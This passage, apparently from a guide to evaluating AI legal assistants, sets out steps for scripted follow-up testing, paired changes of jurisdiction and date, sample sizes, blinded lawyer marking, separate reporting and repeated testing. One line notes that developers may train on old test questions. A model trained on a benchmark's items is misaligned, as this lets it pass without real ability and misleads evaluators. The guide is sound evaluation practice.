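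3. **Answer the follow-up questions.** A tester plays the user from a fixed sheet of facts, and says "I don't know" when the sheet has no answer. Record whether the assistant asked for the missing fact, how many questions it took, and whether the final answer used the reply. Some assistants ask for the state and then ignore it.

4. **Add pairs for place, date and publisher.** Change the city, the fact date or the publisher's label, and nothing else. Include old citations that are right, firm pages that are right and court pages that are out of date. Then remove some amendments from the record the assistant uses. Remove mostly recent ones, since those are what real records tend to lack.

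5. **Use enough pairs.** If a change had no real effect, each pair whose result changed would be equally likely to move in either direction. The chance that six such pairs would all move the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Fewer than six changed pairs can't show much, even if they all agree.

6. **Test the product that people use.** Leave web search on, run each question several times, and save the model version, the date and every page the assistant received.

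7. **Divide the marking.** Software can check whether a deadline appears in the cited section, and an LLM judge from another company can check whether the citation supports the claim. Two lawyers qualified in the place concerned should mark the rest without knowing which assistant wrote the answer. If each answer takes them an hour, 120 conversations would need 240 hours of their time, so a smaller group may have to give them a random sample. Compare the judge with the lawyers separately for each kind of item.

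8. **Report each check separately.** Give the errors caught and the false alarms for place, date, authority and publisher. A single total can hide a serious fault, as it did when Which? gave its highest overall score to a tool that had listed refund companies.

9. **Repeat the test on fixed dates.** Run it every three months, whenever the developer changes the model, and soon after an important amendment takes effect. The answer key needs dates too. A question about an objection in February 2025 should keep its answer, while "How long does my landlord have?" may need a new one. Add fresh questions each time, because developers may have trained on the old ones.

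10. **Try it with people.** Give laypeople the same problem and assign them at random to one of two versions of the assistant, such as one that asks for the state and one that doesn't. Afterwards, ask each person which deadline applies and what they would do next, and have the lawyers mark those replies instead of the assistant's text.
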